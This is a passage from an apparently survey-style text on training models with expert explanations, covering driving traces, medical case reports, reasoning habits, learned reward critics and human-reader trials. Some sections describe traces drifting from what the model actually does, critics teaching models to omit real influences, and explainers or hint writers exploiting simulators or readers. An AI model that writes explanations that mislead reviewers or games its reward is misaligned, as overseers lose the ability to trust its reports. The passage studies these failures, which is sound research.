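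That experiment used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that had never learned to follow instructions. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to learn to interpret explanations during their general training, and they largely have. A current model can act on "compare only the 80s and the 40s" without thousands of examples. Researchers would need to test whether it also ignores the postcode when told to.

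### What later systems kept

The networks in these studies are obsolete. A current language model can write a passable reason for a frog's move or a refused loan without examples of either, so recorded explanations are now more useful for showing a model what form of explanation an expert would use than for teaching it how to explain.

Language models still use a joint objective, but they treat the decision and the explanation as one text and predict each piece of it from everything before it. The order of the two therefore determines which formula applies. If the decision comes first, the model computes *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*), so the explanation cannot affect the decision. If the explanation comes first, the decision can draw on it, as in JOEL. Reasoning models, the subject of the next section, write at length before they answer.

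Explaining a finished decision is also still common. Anyone who asks a chatbot why it gave its last answer is requesting *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*), and so is a company that has a language model explain the output of an older scoring system. Giving a model earlier explanations, as Hase and Bansal did, has become routine because a prompt can include them.

TED's fixed list may remain most useful where the law requires reasons. A bank can have a language model choose from a list of permitted reasons, then have an ordinary program fill in the figures and check them against the applicant's file. The resulting letter is duller, but the model can't give a reason the bank hasn't approved or cite repayments of 45 percent to an applicant whose repayments are 30 percent.

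## Training large models on structured expert reasoning

A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so developers who train it on experts' reasoning may hope for both better decisions and traces that an expert would recognise as explanations. These gains need separate measurements because either can occur without the other.

### A driving model that gives its reasons first

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving system that works this way. It takes in two seconds of video from two front cameras, writes a short trace such as "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds. ("Ego" is the field's word for the car itself.)

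The researchers found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were vague and only advised caution. Others cited things that had little to do with the decision, such as sunny weather. Still others cited events that hadn't happened at the time of the decision, because the people writing them had watched the whole clip. The Frogger network of Ehsan and colleagues also had this third fault, since its input included the board after the move.

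NVIDIA's remedy is a format called "chain of causation". Each trace has to link a driving decision from a fixed list of 15 to causes that were visible beforehand. Seven of the decisions concern speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight concern steering, such as turning or changing lanes. The causes are open-ended, so a labeller can name any object, signal or road feature that mattered.

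1. The team selects 20-second clips in which the car makes a clear decision, and marks a moment typically half a second before it starts to react.
2. The labeller watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes whatever might influence the driver.
3. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, rejects the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and picks at most one speed decision and one steering decision.
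4. The labeller writes a trace that cites only causes noted in step 2, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.
5. A second labeller checks the result, and experienced auditors review 10 to 20 percent of the clips again.

The checkers prefer immediate causes to background ones. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, the trace should say that it stopped for the car in front.

GPT-5 wrote most of the traces, following similar steps. The finished dataset covers 700,000 clips, and human-verified traces make up roughly a tenth of it. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 by answering true-or-false questions about the decision and its causes, and its grades agreed with human ones 92 percent of the time. The structured traces scored 132.8 percent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. That figure probably overstates the format's advantage, since the questions cover what the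 format requires.

The drivers never gave a reason. A labeller or GPT-5 inferred one from the outside, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Hiding what happened next in step 2 is a good safeguard against hindsight, but if a driver slowed down because a passenger complained, the trace will still explain it by something on the road.

### The effect on driving

To measure the effect of the traces, the researchers fine-tuned models on the same clips with and without them. Each model proposed six paths, and its score was the average distance in metres between the real path and the closest of the six. A third version first listed simple actions such as "steer left", without giving causes.

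| Test clips | Model size (billions of weights) | Path only | Actions, then path | Trace, then path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given | 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, no route given | 3 | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary, route given | 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult, route given | 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The traces helped in every row, and most on the difficult clips, where the error fell by about 12 percent. But about half of that improvement also appeared when the model only listed its actions. The rest may come from stating the causes, or from the extra computation that a longer text allows before the model chooses a path.

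The model also drove through 75 difficult scenes in a simulator. It left the road in 11 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the model without traces. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, which the abstract reports as a 25 percent reduction. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so that difference could easily be chance.

### Rewarding the trace

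After fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning. One reward came from another model, which graded each trace from 0 to 5 by how well it matched the reference trace. A second reward was for consistency between the trace and the planned path. A program converted the path into simple actions, compared them with the actions the trace described, and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A third reward was for safe driving.

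| Training | Trace grade | Consistency of trace and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for trace | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for trace and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row matters most for anyone who plans to oversee a system by reading its explanations. When training rewarded only the trace, the traces became much more like the reference explanations but less accurate about what the car would do. A reviewer who read the traces without watching the car would have noticed the improvement but not the loss of accuracy.

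Adding the consistency reward fixed this and also reduced the path error. But the reward checks only the action, so if the car stops for a red light and the trace gives a pedestrian as the reason, the consistency score is still 1. The part of the model that plans the path also receives the images directly, so it can respond to something the trace leaves out. A later section covers tests for this.

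### Learning from doctors' case reports

Medicine has a large supply of expert-written explanations because doctors publish case reports about rare or puzzling patients, and often explain how they ruled out other diagnoses. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 98,994 such reports and kept those containing the word "differential", as in differential diagnosis, the comparison of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Language models converted each report into a description of the patient, a numbered list of the doctors' reasons, and a diagnosis. After further filtering, 14,489 cases remained, including 897 for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them and judged that 93 percent of the reasoning was relevant and true to the original report.

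One patient had Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, and became psychotic after a liver transplant. The report gives three reasons for the final diagnosis of schizophrenia:

- The Wilson disease had not returned, because a brain scan showed no copper.
- The transplant drug tacrolimus was not responsible, because its level in the blood hadn't risen before the psychosis began.
- There was no evidence of drug use or another illness that could cause psychosis.

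All three fit the pattern "A would explain the symptoms, but finding F rules it out".

Wu and colleagues measure how many of the doctors' reasons a model's trace contains. If *Rᵢ* is the set of reasons in report *i* and *Tᵢ* the set in the model's trace, then over *N* cases

reasoning recall = (1/*N*) Σ |*Rᵢ* ∩ *Tᵢ*| / |*Rᵢ*|

A model that gives one of three reasons in one case and two of four in the next has an average recall of (0.33 + 0.50) / 2, or about 42 percent. Another language model judges whether each reason is present. A physician checked 89 of its judgements and agreed with 84.

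Recall doesn't penalize wrong reasons. Wu and colleagues chose it because doctors don't write down every reason, so an extra one in the trace isn't necessarily a mistake. But a model could score well by listing every disease it can. Across the models tested, longer traces tended to have higher recall (correlation 0.79).

### Diagnosis and explanation after fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the training cases. Each model first rewrote the numbered reasons as connected prose for its own training, because a stronger model could have added knowledge that wasn't in them.

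| Model | Recall | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 41% → 52% | 25% → 30% | 38% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 49% | 16% → 28% | 33% → 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% → 49% | 17% → 25% | 29% → 43% |

On average, recall rose by 29 percent in relative terms and ten-attempt accuracy by 41 percent. The abstract gives these figures the other way round. Accuracy also rose on 302 cases from a Boston hospital that weren't in the training data, which suggests that the models learned more than the style of one dataset.

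Llama's results show why gains in accuracy and recall should be considered separately. Its accuracy rose by nearly 15 points over ten attempts, but its recall of the doctors' reasons rose by only 3.4 points, and the margins of error for recall before and after training overlap. Some of the improvement in recall may be a side effect of better diagnosis, because the researchers scored the trace from a correct attempt whenever there was one. They didn't train a model on the diagnoses alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from training on the reasons.

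Like most written explanations, the reports came after the decision, so a model trained on them learns how doctors argue in print.

### Medical results from 2026

*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) uses the same doctors' reasons but warns that simply copying them "may encourage superficial pattern imitation". Its method follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into parts such as a claim, the facts that support it and the rule that connects them. Training has three stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced.

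*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical models, gives some reason for that caution. It found that distillation, where one model learns from another's traces, improved the answers but made the written reasoning worse. Even when both models reached the right diagnosis, the distilled model's reasoning contained noticeably more errors. A diagnosis is only a word or two, so a correct one is weak evidence that the many preceding claims about symptoms and tests are also correct. The audited traces came from models, so training on doctors' reasons may not have the same effect, but if it did, Wu and colleagues' recall score wouldn't detect it.

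Models may not need experts' reasoning patterns to diagnose well. Expert physicians are thought to use schemas, which are reusable mental outlines of a type of case. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converted models' reasoning traces into diagrams of findings and candidate diseases, and compared the diagrams for clinically similar patients. The models diagnosed well, but their traces showed no evidence of consistent schemas. Reading a model's reasoning about one patient would therefore give someone little idea how it would reason about the next.

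### Good habits and wrong solutions

In other tasks, the form of the reasoning strongly affected the answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of the same size, started out equally poor at the game. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

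The researchers noticed that Qwen already had four habits that Llama mostly lacked:

- checking results;
- backtracking when an approach fails;
- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the target.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a human expert, wrote the examples.

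With these examples, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Control examples with empty traces, or with meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent. This rules out extra computation as the explanation, which the driving experiment could not rule out. Every set of examples included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other habits would have been enough without it.

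The researchers also made a set of examples that showed the same habits but had only wrong solutions. Llama did as well when trained on these as on correct examples. Li and colleagues had found something similar when they trained models on incorrect traces. Here, the wrong examples clearly worked because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers, so a model with the habit of checking could learn to get the sums right.

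A bank would still need accurate notes for training. Rewarding correct decisions might make up for wrong decisions in the examples, but nothing would correct wrong reasons. A model could learn to refuse the right applicants and still write the wrong explanations it learned from the notes.

### Three kinds of inference

In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of inference separately instead of relying on them to emerge. The kinds come from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and each is a way to infer one of three things (a hypothesis *H*, a rule *R* or an observation *O*) from the other two.

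| Inference | Form | Puzzle used for training | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | *H* + *R* → *O* | Find true and false values that satisfy a set of logical formulas | Repayments are 45% and the limit is 40%, so the bank will refuse |
| Induction | *H* + *O* → *R* | Fill in the missing term of a sequence | The bank refused everyone above 40%, so that must be the limit |
| Abduction | *O* + *R* → *H* | Work back from a goal to the facts that would establish it | She suddenly missed three payments, so perhaps she lost her job |

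A program generated the puzzles and checked the answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and a simple layout that separated the reasoning from the answer, producing one specialist model for each kind of inference. Hu and colleagues merged the three models by multiplying the weights by 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction, then adding the results. They then gave the merged model and the original the same training in mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science.

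| Model | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 37.8 | 48.1 |
| Original, then mathematics | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Merged, then mathematics | 39.0 | 48.8 |

Surprisingly, training on artificial puzzles improved scores on ordinary exams, but the gains were modest. For the larger model, merging the specialists did not raise the average score above that of the deduction specialist alone. Hu and colleagues mention an improvement of over 10 percent, but that figure counts a problem as solved if any of the three specialists solved it, which amounts to allowing three attempts.

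They also had another model count the sentences in the traces that showed each of three kinds of inference. For abduction, it looked for explanation patterns such as "to account for X, suppose Y". All three kinds became more common after training, so training can increase the use of a form of explanation without any human examples if the tasks reward it. The count doesn't show whether the sentences were sensible, and nobody tested whether the traces had become easier to follow.

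### What a reward for answers leaves out

Hu and colleagues designed puzzles that are hard to solve without the intended kind of inference. In most tasks, many kinds of reasoning trace lead to the right answer, so rewarding the answer doesn't favor one kind over another.

Suppose the bank trains its model with a reward of 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise. For the second applicant, whom the bank should refuse, the model writes four traces, and three of them reach the correct decision. A common training method, which both NVIDIA and Hu and colleagues used, compares each trace's reward with the group's average, here 0.75. It makes traces that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

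| Trace | Decision | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments take 45% of her income, above the limit of 40%. | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |
| 1080/2400 .45 .4 no | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |
| Many borrowers in her postcode default. | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |
| She has a steady job and no missed payments. | Approve | 0 | −0.75 |

Training reinforces the first three traces equally, although only the first resembles an officer's explanation. If the second style leads to correct decisions slightly more often on other files, it will gradually become dominant.

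The usual objective does contain something that slows this down:

maximise (average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's text have changed. If the starting model writes like a person, this term helps keep it writing that way. But it discourages changes to every feature of the starting model's writing, useful or not, and developers often set β low to let the model improve. Hu and colleagues used 0.001 in their first stage.

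Gandhi and colleagues saw such a drift in Countdown. Qwen at first checked its work in words, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A reader could still verify the final sum but could no longer see why the model had dropped its earlier attempts. When Llama started with all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking, while subgoals and working backwards faded. Readers would arguably most want the two that faded, because they show what each step is for.

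The model did keep both habits when the examples paired them only with backtracking, so their loss wasn't inevitable. Countdown is also a narrow game in which blind trial and error works well, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

### Learning the reward from experts

One way to keep traces close to human forms is to reward the resemblance. It would be difficult to write a formula for what makes an officer's explanation good, but a program can try to learn one from examples. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour close to the best choice.

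*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to reasoning traces.

1. Collect traces from experts and traces from the model.
2. Train a critic, a second model, to tell them apart.
3. Convert the critic's judgement into a reward, either for the whole trace or for smaller pieces of it.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the model write traces that earn more.

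The method is adversarial because the model improves by making its text harder for the critic to distinguish from an expert's. In the standard version, the reward is log(*D* / (1 − *D*)), where *D* is the probability the critic assigns to the text having come from an expert. The reward is 1.39 when *D* is 0.8, 0 when it is 0.5, and −1.39 when it is 0.2.

Fine-tuning on the experts' traces would be simpler, but the model would see only good examples. A critic gives the model feedback on its own traces, including on mistakes no expert would make. After training, the critic can also choose the best of several traces or identify the step where one goes wrong, even though nobody labelled individual steps.

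A critic can pick up superficial differences as well as important ones. According to *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models asked to reason like students are more coherent, wordy and confident than real students recorded thinking aloud. A critic could tell model from student by length alone, and the model might then learn to be brief without reasoning any more like a person.

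In the bank example, a critic trained on officers' notes would probably score the trace about the 40 percent limit above the string of numbers or the remark about the postcode. But it would also give a low score to "the form was a mess, so I was wary", because officers leave that out of their notes. If untidiness did influence the model, the reward would train it to omit this from its traces, because the critic measures only plausibility.

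*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to train a critic that compares only final answers with experts' answers, such as popular replies on the question site Stack Exchange. This is useful in fields without an answer key, but it doesn't make traces more human, because a trace can take any form that leads to a good answer.

The expert may also be another model. *rePIRL* (2026) discusses learning from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces are often long and repetitive. It suggests combining the learned reward with a penalty for length, which is easier than removing the repetition from every example. A bank could likewise add a penalty for citing figures that aren't in the applicant's file. But if the bank's demonstrations came from another model, the learned reward would pull the traces towards that model's habits instead of those of the bank's officers.

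## Whether the explanations help the people who read them

A critic trained on officers' notes rewards a machine for sounding like an officer. The officer who reviews the machine's decisions needs to catch its mistakes, and the applicant needs to know what to change, but an explanation can sound right without helping with either.

### Four measures

Researchers who say that an explanation is good may mean any of four things:

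- It resembles what a person wrote about the same case, as in the *LITEX* similarity scores.
- Readers rate it highly, as in the Frogger studies.
- Readers can use it to predict what the machine will do on new cases, which is simulatability.
- Readers make better decisions with it than without it.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls the last of these utility, meaning that the explanation helps its users reach their goal. Plausibility roughly covers the first two.

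An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. The bank's machine refuses the first applicant, who earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,500. It has overlooked a second job that pays her another 1,000, so the true share is 37.5 percent and the bank should approve her. An officer reviews the refusal with one of two explanations:

- A: "On 3,000 a month, half her pay would go out again on debt. One bad month and she misses a payment."
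- B: "Repayments are more than 40% of income. The system refuses every applicant above 40%."

| Measure (invented results) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with an officer's own note | 70% | 15% |
| Average rating for clarity, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Machine's decisions that readers predict correctly, out of 10 new files | 6 | 10 |
| Officers who notice the mistake and approve her, out of 10 | 7 | 2 |

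Explanation B gives the machine's rule, so readers can predict its decisions perfectly, but they can't see which income it used. Explanation A gives the income as 3,000, which an officer can check against the payslips. If the mistake had instead been an outdated limit, because the bank had raised it to 55 percent last month, B would have helped more. Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on what kind of mistake the machine makes.

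Real ratings can mislead in the same way. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In the first, how much people trusted or preferred different styles of explanation didn't predict how well they performed on the same tasks. In the second, the design that helped people most got the least favourable ratings.

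### High ratings without better learning

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. A system meets it only if people who study what the system has learned then perform better themselves. Researchers now test this by comparing two groups:

effect = average score after studying the explanation − average score after self-study

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, applied this test to explanations written by language models. They wanted to teach people a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which is to choose the test that rules out the most possibilities whatever its result. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them into four and four is best. The information it yields is

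−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the gates in the smaller group. A four-four split yields 1 bit, and a split into one and seven yields only 0.54.

A learning program first derived the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models that specialise in code then described the rules in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models scored the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth. When the rules had uninformative names, the combined explanations scored higher than those a single model wrote directly from the rules.

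The judges also preferred the new method's explanations to handwritten ones from two earlier projects, about a game and a sorting procedure, even though the handwritten ones had helped people learn. The judges were less good at noticing errors. For one of the three circuit tasks, several high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, so the researchers checked the top quarter by hand and picked a correct one.

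The trial's analysis included 144 people: 40 taught themselves from examples, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations written by experts. Everyone saw visual feedback on their answers while learning. They then chose the first test to run in 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all of these problems.

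The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem, even for people who read the experts' explanations. The experts' explanations helped only in later, exploratory comparisons. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who taught themselves. Those who read the models' explanations had no advantage.

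That benefit is uncertain, because the 56 people were split into three small groups and a single problem is a crude way to identify able learners. On the other two kinds of problem, the advantage was limited to narrower subgroups. For list searches, it appeared only among able people who read slowly. For water pipes, it appeared only among able people who read quickly, and only on the harder problems. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

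The finding that the judges' scores didn't predict learning is better supported, though it also has a gap. The judges had the experts' short circuit explanations as reference answers but didn't compare the models' explanations with them. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models wrote too much, since the experts' texts were brief and stuck to the central rule. Nobody tested a shortened version of the models' text, so length remains a plausible cause.

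### When an explanation makes people worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) showed that an explanation can also do harm, using the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because adults already play noughts and crosses too well to improve much.

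A program learned how to win and expressed its strategy in terms of pairs. A player has a pair if she holds two of the three territories she needs and the third is free.

- To win in one move, complete a set of three.
- To win in two moves, make two pairs while leaving your opponent none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make one pair, which forces your opponent to block it, and do so in a way that lets you make two pairs next while your opponent has none.

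Participants solved 15 positions, trained on nine others and then solved 15 more. During training, everyone saw which moves were right, but only one group saw the program's reasons, in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each group.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No detectable difference |
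| Two | Better than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation harms learners if it contains more rules than they can take in, because they then apply an incomplete strategy. It does not help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem from scratch, as with winning in one move. When participants wrote down their strategies, none described well how to win in three moves.

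The theory fits the results, but this wasn't an independent test because the researchers used answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in. The sample was also small, and a separate test on students had only nine usable participants. Still, the harm is easy to imagine at a bank whose true policy is to refuse applicants above 40 percent unless they have savings, a guarantor or a fixed-rate mortgage. A new officer who reads the whole policy but remembers only the limit may do worse than a colleague who has only looked at fifty old files.

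### Confidence and accuracy in melanoma diagnosis

Experts might benefit more than beginners, since they already know the terms. In the best-known test of this, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that tells melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms. It learned from explanations that dermatologists had added to images, and it names the features it found and marks where they are.

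Naming the feature addresses a weakness of heat maps. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds something suspicious there, she will assume the machine based its decision on the same thing. But the machine may have based it on a ruler or a surgical pen mark in that area.

The study by Chanda and colleagues had 116 participants, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. The system's explanations closely matched those of dermatologists. The explanations also significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the machine, compared with a system that gave only a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues set out to assess diagnostic accuracy too, but in their title and abstract they claim benefits only for confidence and trust.

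More confidence isn't necessarily an improvement. If a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time becomes surer of every diagnosis, she also becomes surer of the 20 percent she gets wrong, and may be less likely to order a biopsy that would have revealed the mistake.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested doctors' accuracy directly. The researchers note that the earlier findings rested mainly on what doctors said about themselves. In the new study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the machine's diagnosis alone and then with its explanation added. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a doctor identified correctly.

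The doctors' average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that 2.8-point gain is roughly half an image per doctor. Results varied a lot between doctors: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Even this gain is hard to interpret, because the doctors had already seen the same images in the first phase and some may have improved just from a second look. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped. The eye-tracking results suggest that doctors engage with the system, because they looked around more when they disagreed with it, but these results don't show whether the explanations caused the improvement.

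### Training explanations to teach a student model

If resemblance and ratings are unreliable guides, developers could instead train models to produce explanations that have the effect they want. This takes many rounds of trial and error, and having people read every attempt would be slow and expensive. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) used a second model as the reader instead.

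In this setup, the teacher is the model whose decisions need explaining, for example one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The explainer highlights the words in a review that affected the teacher's decision. The student is a model that tries to predict the teacher's decisions. Its simulatability score is the share of new reviews on which its prediction matches the teacher's decision.

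Training alternates between two steps:

1. The student practises on reviews with highlights. It tries to reduce

   mismatch with the teacher's decisions + β × mismatch with the teacher's highlights

   where β sets how much the highlights count.
2. The explainer changes its highlights so that the student agrees with the teacher more often on other reviews, which come without highlights.

The teacher stays the same, and the explainer learns only how much weight to give each of the teacher's 48 attention heads. Each head is a part of the network that distributes attention over the words of a review.

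| Explanations given to the student | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Plain average of all heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Trained explainer | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

A student given 500 reviews with trained highlights predicted the teacher's answers better than one given 2,000 reviews without them. The advantage over untrained highlights shrank as the number of reviews grew. With 2,000 reviews, an untrained method that used only the last layer's heads also reached 91.5 percent. The gains were smaller for photographs. On a third task, judging translations, one untrained method did about as well as the trained highlights.

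The explainer's highlights came to resemble human explanations, although it was not trained on any. Fernandes and colleagues compared the highlights with words that people had marked as reasons in film reviews. A marked word scored higher than an unmarked one 73 percent of the time, against 68 percent for a plain average of attention heads. Using the human markings to pick the single best head gave 75 percent. For photographs, three volunteers ranked four kinds of highlight by how closely they matched how the volunteers would explain a similar decision, and the trained highlights came first.

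This probably worked because the teacher judged reviews on much the same grounds as people do, such as whether they contain words like "dull". If the teacher were the postcode machine, the same training should make the highlights less and less like the officers' reasons, because a student needs the postcode to predict that machine's decisions.

However, a student model may learn in ways that people can't. In some earlier attempts at this kind of training, the explainer gave away the teacher's decision through a trivial code, such as highlighting only punctuation marks or only common words like "the". People learn nothing from such a code, even though a program can learn to read it perfectly. Fernandes and colleagues reduce this risk by testing the student without highlights, so it has no code to read. They didn't test whether the explanations helped people predict the teacher's decisions.

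### Training explanations on readers' decisions

Shu and colleagues' method, HD-RL, started from human readers instead. The task was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. They collected 2,260 posts that people published on Reddit before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-5.4 write a counterpart to each from a summary.

Three leading language models wrote hints for readers, following examples that experts had annotated. Each hint had to fit the template "Look for [type of phrasing] like '[example]'", and none gave a verdict, so that readers would check the text for themselves.

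Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions using these hints. They were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 61.2 percent of the human posts but only 41.2 percent of the AI ones.

The models had learned the experts' pattern but not the strategy for using it, and they often filled the pattern with the wrong facts. One AI-written post describes its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint can describe this phrase as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine. The models tended to point to human-sounding features whether a person or an AI had written the post. When the hint for an AI post focused on signs of AI, readers were right 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent when it focused on signs of a human author. The posts in the two groups may have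 differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

### The simulator and the reward

The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator of readers, which predicts from a post and a hint how likely readers are to answer "AI". On new posts it predicted individual answers correctly 71.0 percent of the time. Readers who see the same post and hint don't always agree, so the researchers estimate that the best possible score is 72.9 percent. Without the hints, the simulator scored 60.8 percent, so it had learned something about how hints affect people.

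They then trained an open model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that the simulator expected to help. If *q* is the predicted probability that a reader gives the correct answer, the reward for a hint is

*r* = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

A hint that leaves readers guessing (*q* = 0.5) gets a reward of 0.31. The reward is 0.89 at *q* = 0.9 and −1.30 at *q* = 0.1. The logarithm therefore lowers the reward for a misleading hint more than it raises the reward for a helpful one, and the −5 stops extreme predictions from dominating the training. The rest of the training followed the method described in the previous section, with eight hints per post and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers added a small penalty for long hints.

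### The trial with human readers

The final trial tested the trained model on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 posts not used in training. Each participant saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6. The first was HD-RL, and the second was trained with a simulator of an AI reader instead of human readers. The third was rewarded when its own verdict on the post was correct, and the fourth learned from an AI judge that picked the better of two hints.

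The table shows readers' accuracy as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between posts and between people.

| What the hints were trained on | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers' decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| An AI reader's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

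HD-RL did clearly better than the other three. Training on preferences did worst, most likely because the judge picked a hint that focused on human-sounding features 83.6 percent of the time, even for AI posts.

In testing, the version in the third row correctly identified who had written a post 85.7 percent of the time, but its hints did little to help readers do the same. An AI reader was also a poor substitute for human readers. It got 76.4 percent of the original posts right with hints that barely helped people, so its decisions revealed little about what people need to be told.

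The trial had no group without hints, so it shows that HD-RL's hints are better than the other three kinds, but not that they are better than no hints. The 51.3 percent can't serve as a baseline because those readers also had hints, which other models had written for other posts. HD-RL's hints add a lot if people can identify only half of such posts unaided, but if people can identify 60 percent, HD-RL's hints add little and the other kinds make readers less accurate.

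The groups also ranged from 119 to 230 people, which is far more uneven than one would expect if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. Perhaps the researchers used unequal chances, or perhaps more people dropped out of some groups than others, in which case the remaining readers may have differed from one group to the next.

### What a model can learn to exploit

A model trained against a simulator can learn to write hints that score well with the simulator but don't help people. The simulator was trained on hints from three other models, so its predictions may be wrong for the new kinds of hint that Qwen produces during training. If it wrongly predicts that a certain phrase helps readers, training will make that phrase more common. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this problem but can't fully prevent it.

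Testing the hints on people was the right check, and it showed that at least part of the improvement was real. Comparing the simulator's predictions for the finished hints with readers' actual answers would show how much of the predicted improvement did not occur. A developer could then collect readers' decisions on the new hints, retrain the simulator on them and repeat the process.

The model could also exploit its readers, because the reward depends on whether the reader reaches the right answer, not on whether the hint is a good reason for it. In the published examples, HD-RL's hints point to hedging both in a post by a person and in one by an AI, so hedging by itself can't be a reliable sign of either. But the hints for AI posts also use words such as "balanced" and "structured", while those for human posts mention awkward or imperfect wording. Readers may have picked up the model's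 answer from these words without learning to judge the posts. Researchers could test this by giving people a few posts without hints afterwards and checking whether they still did better.

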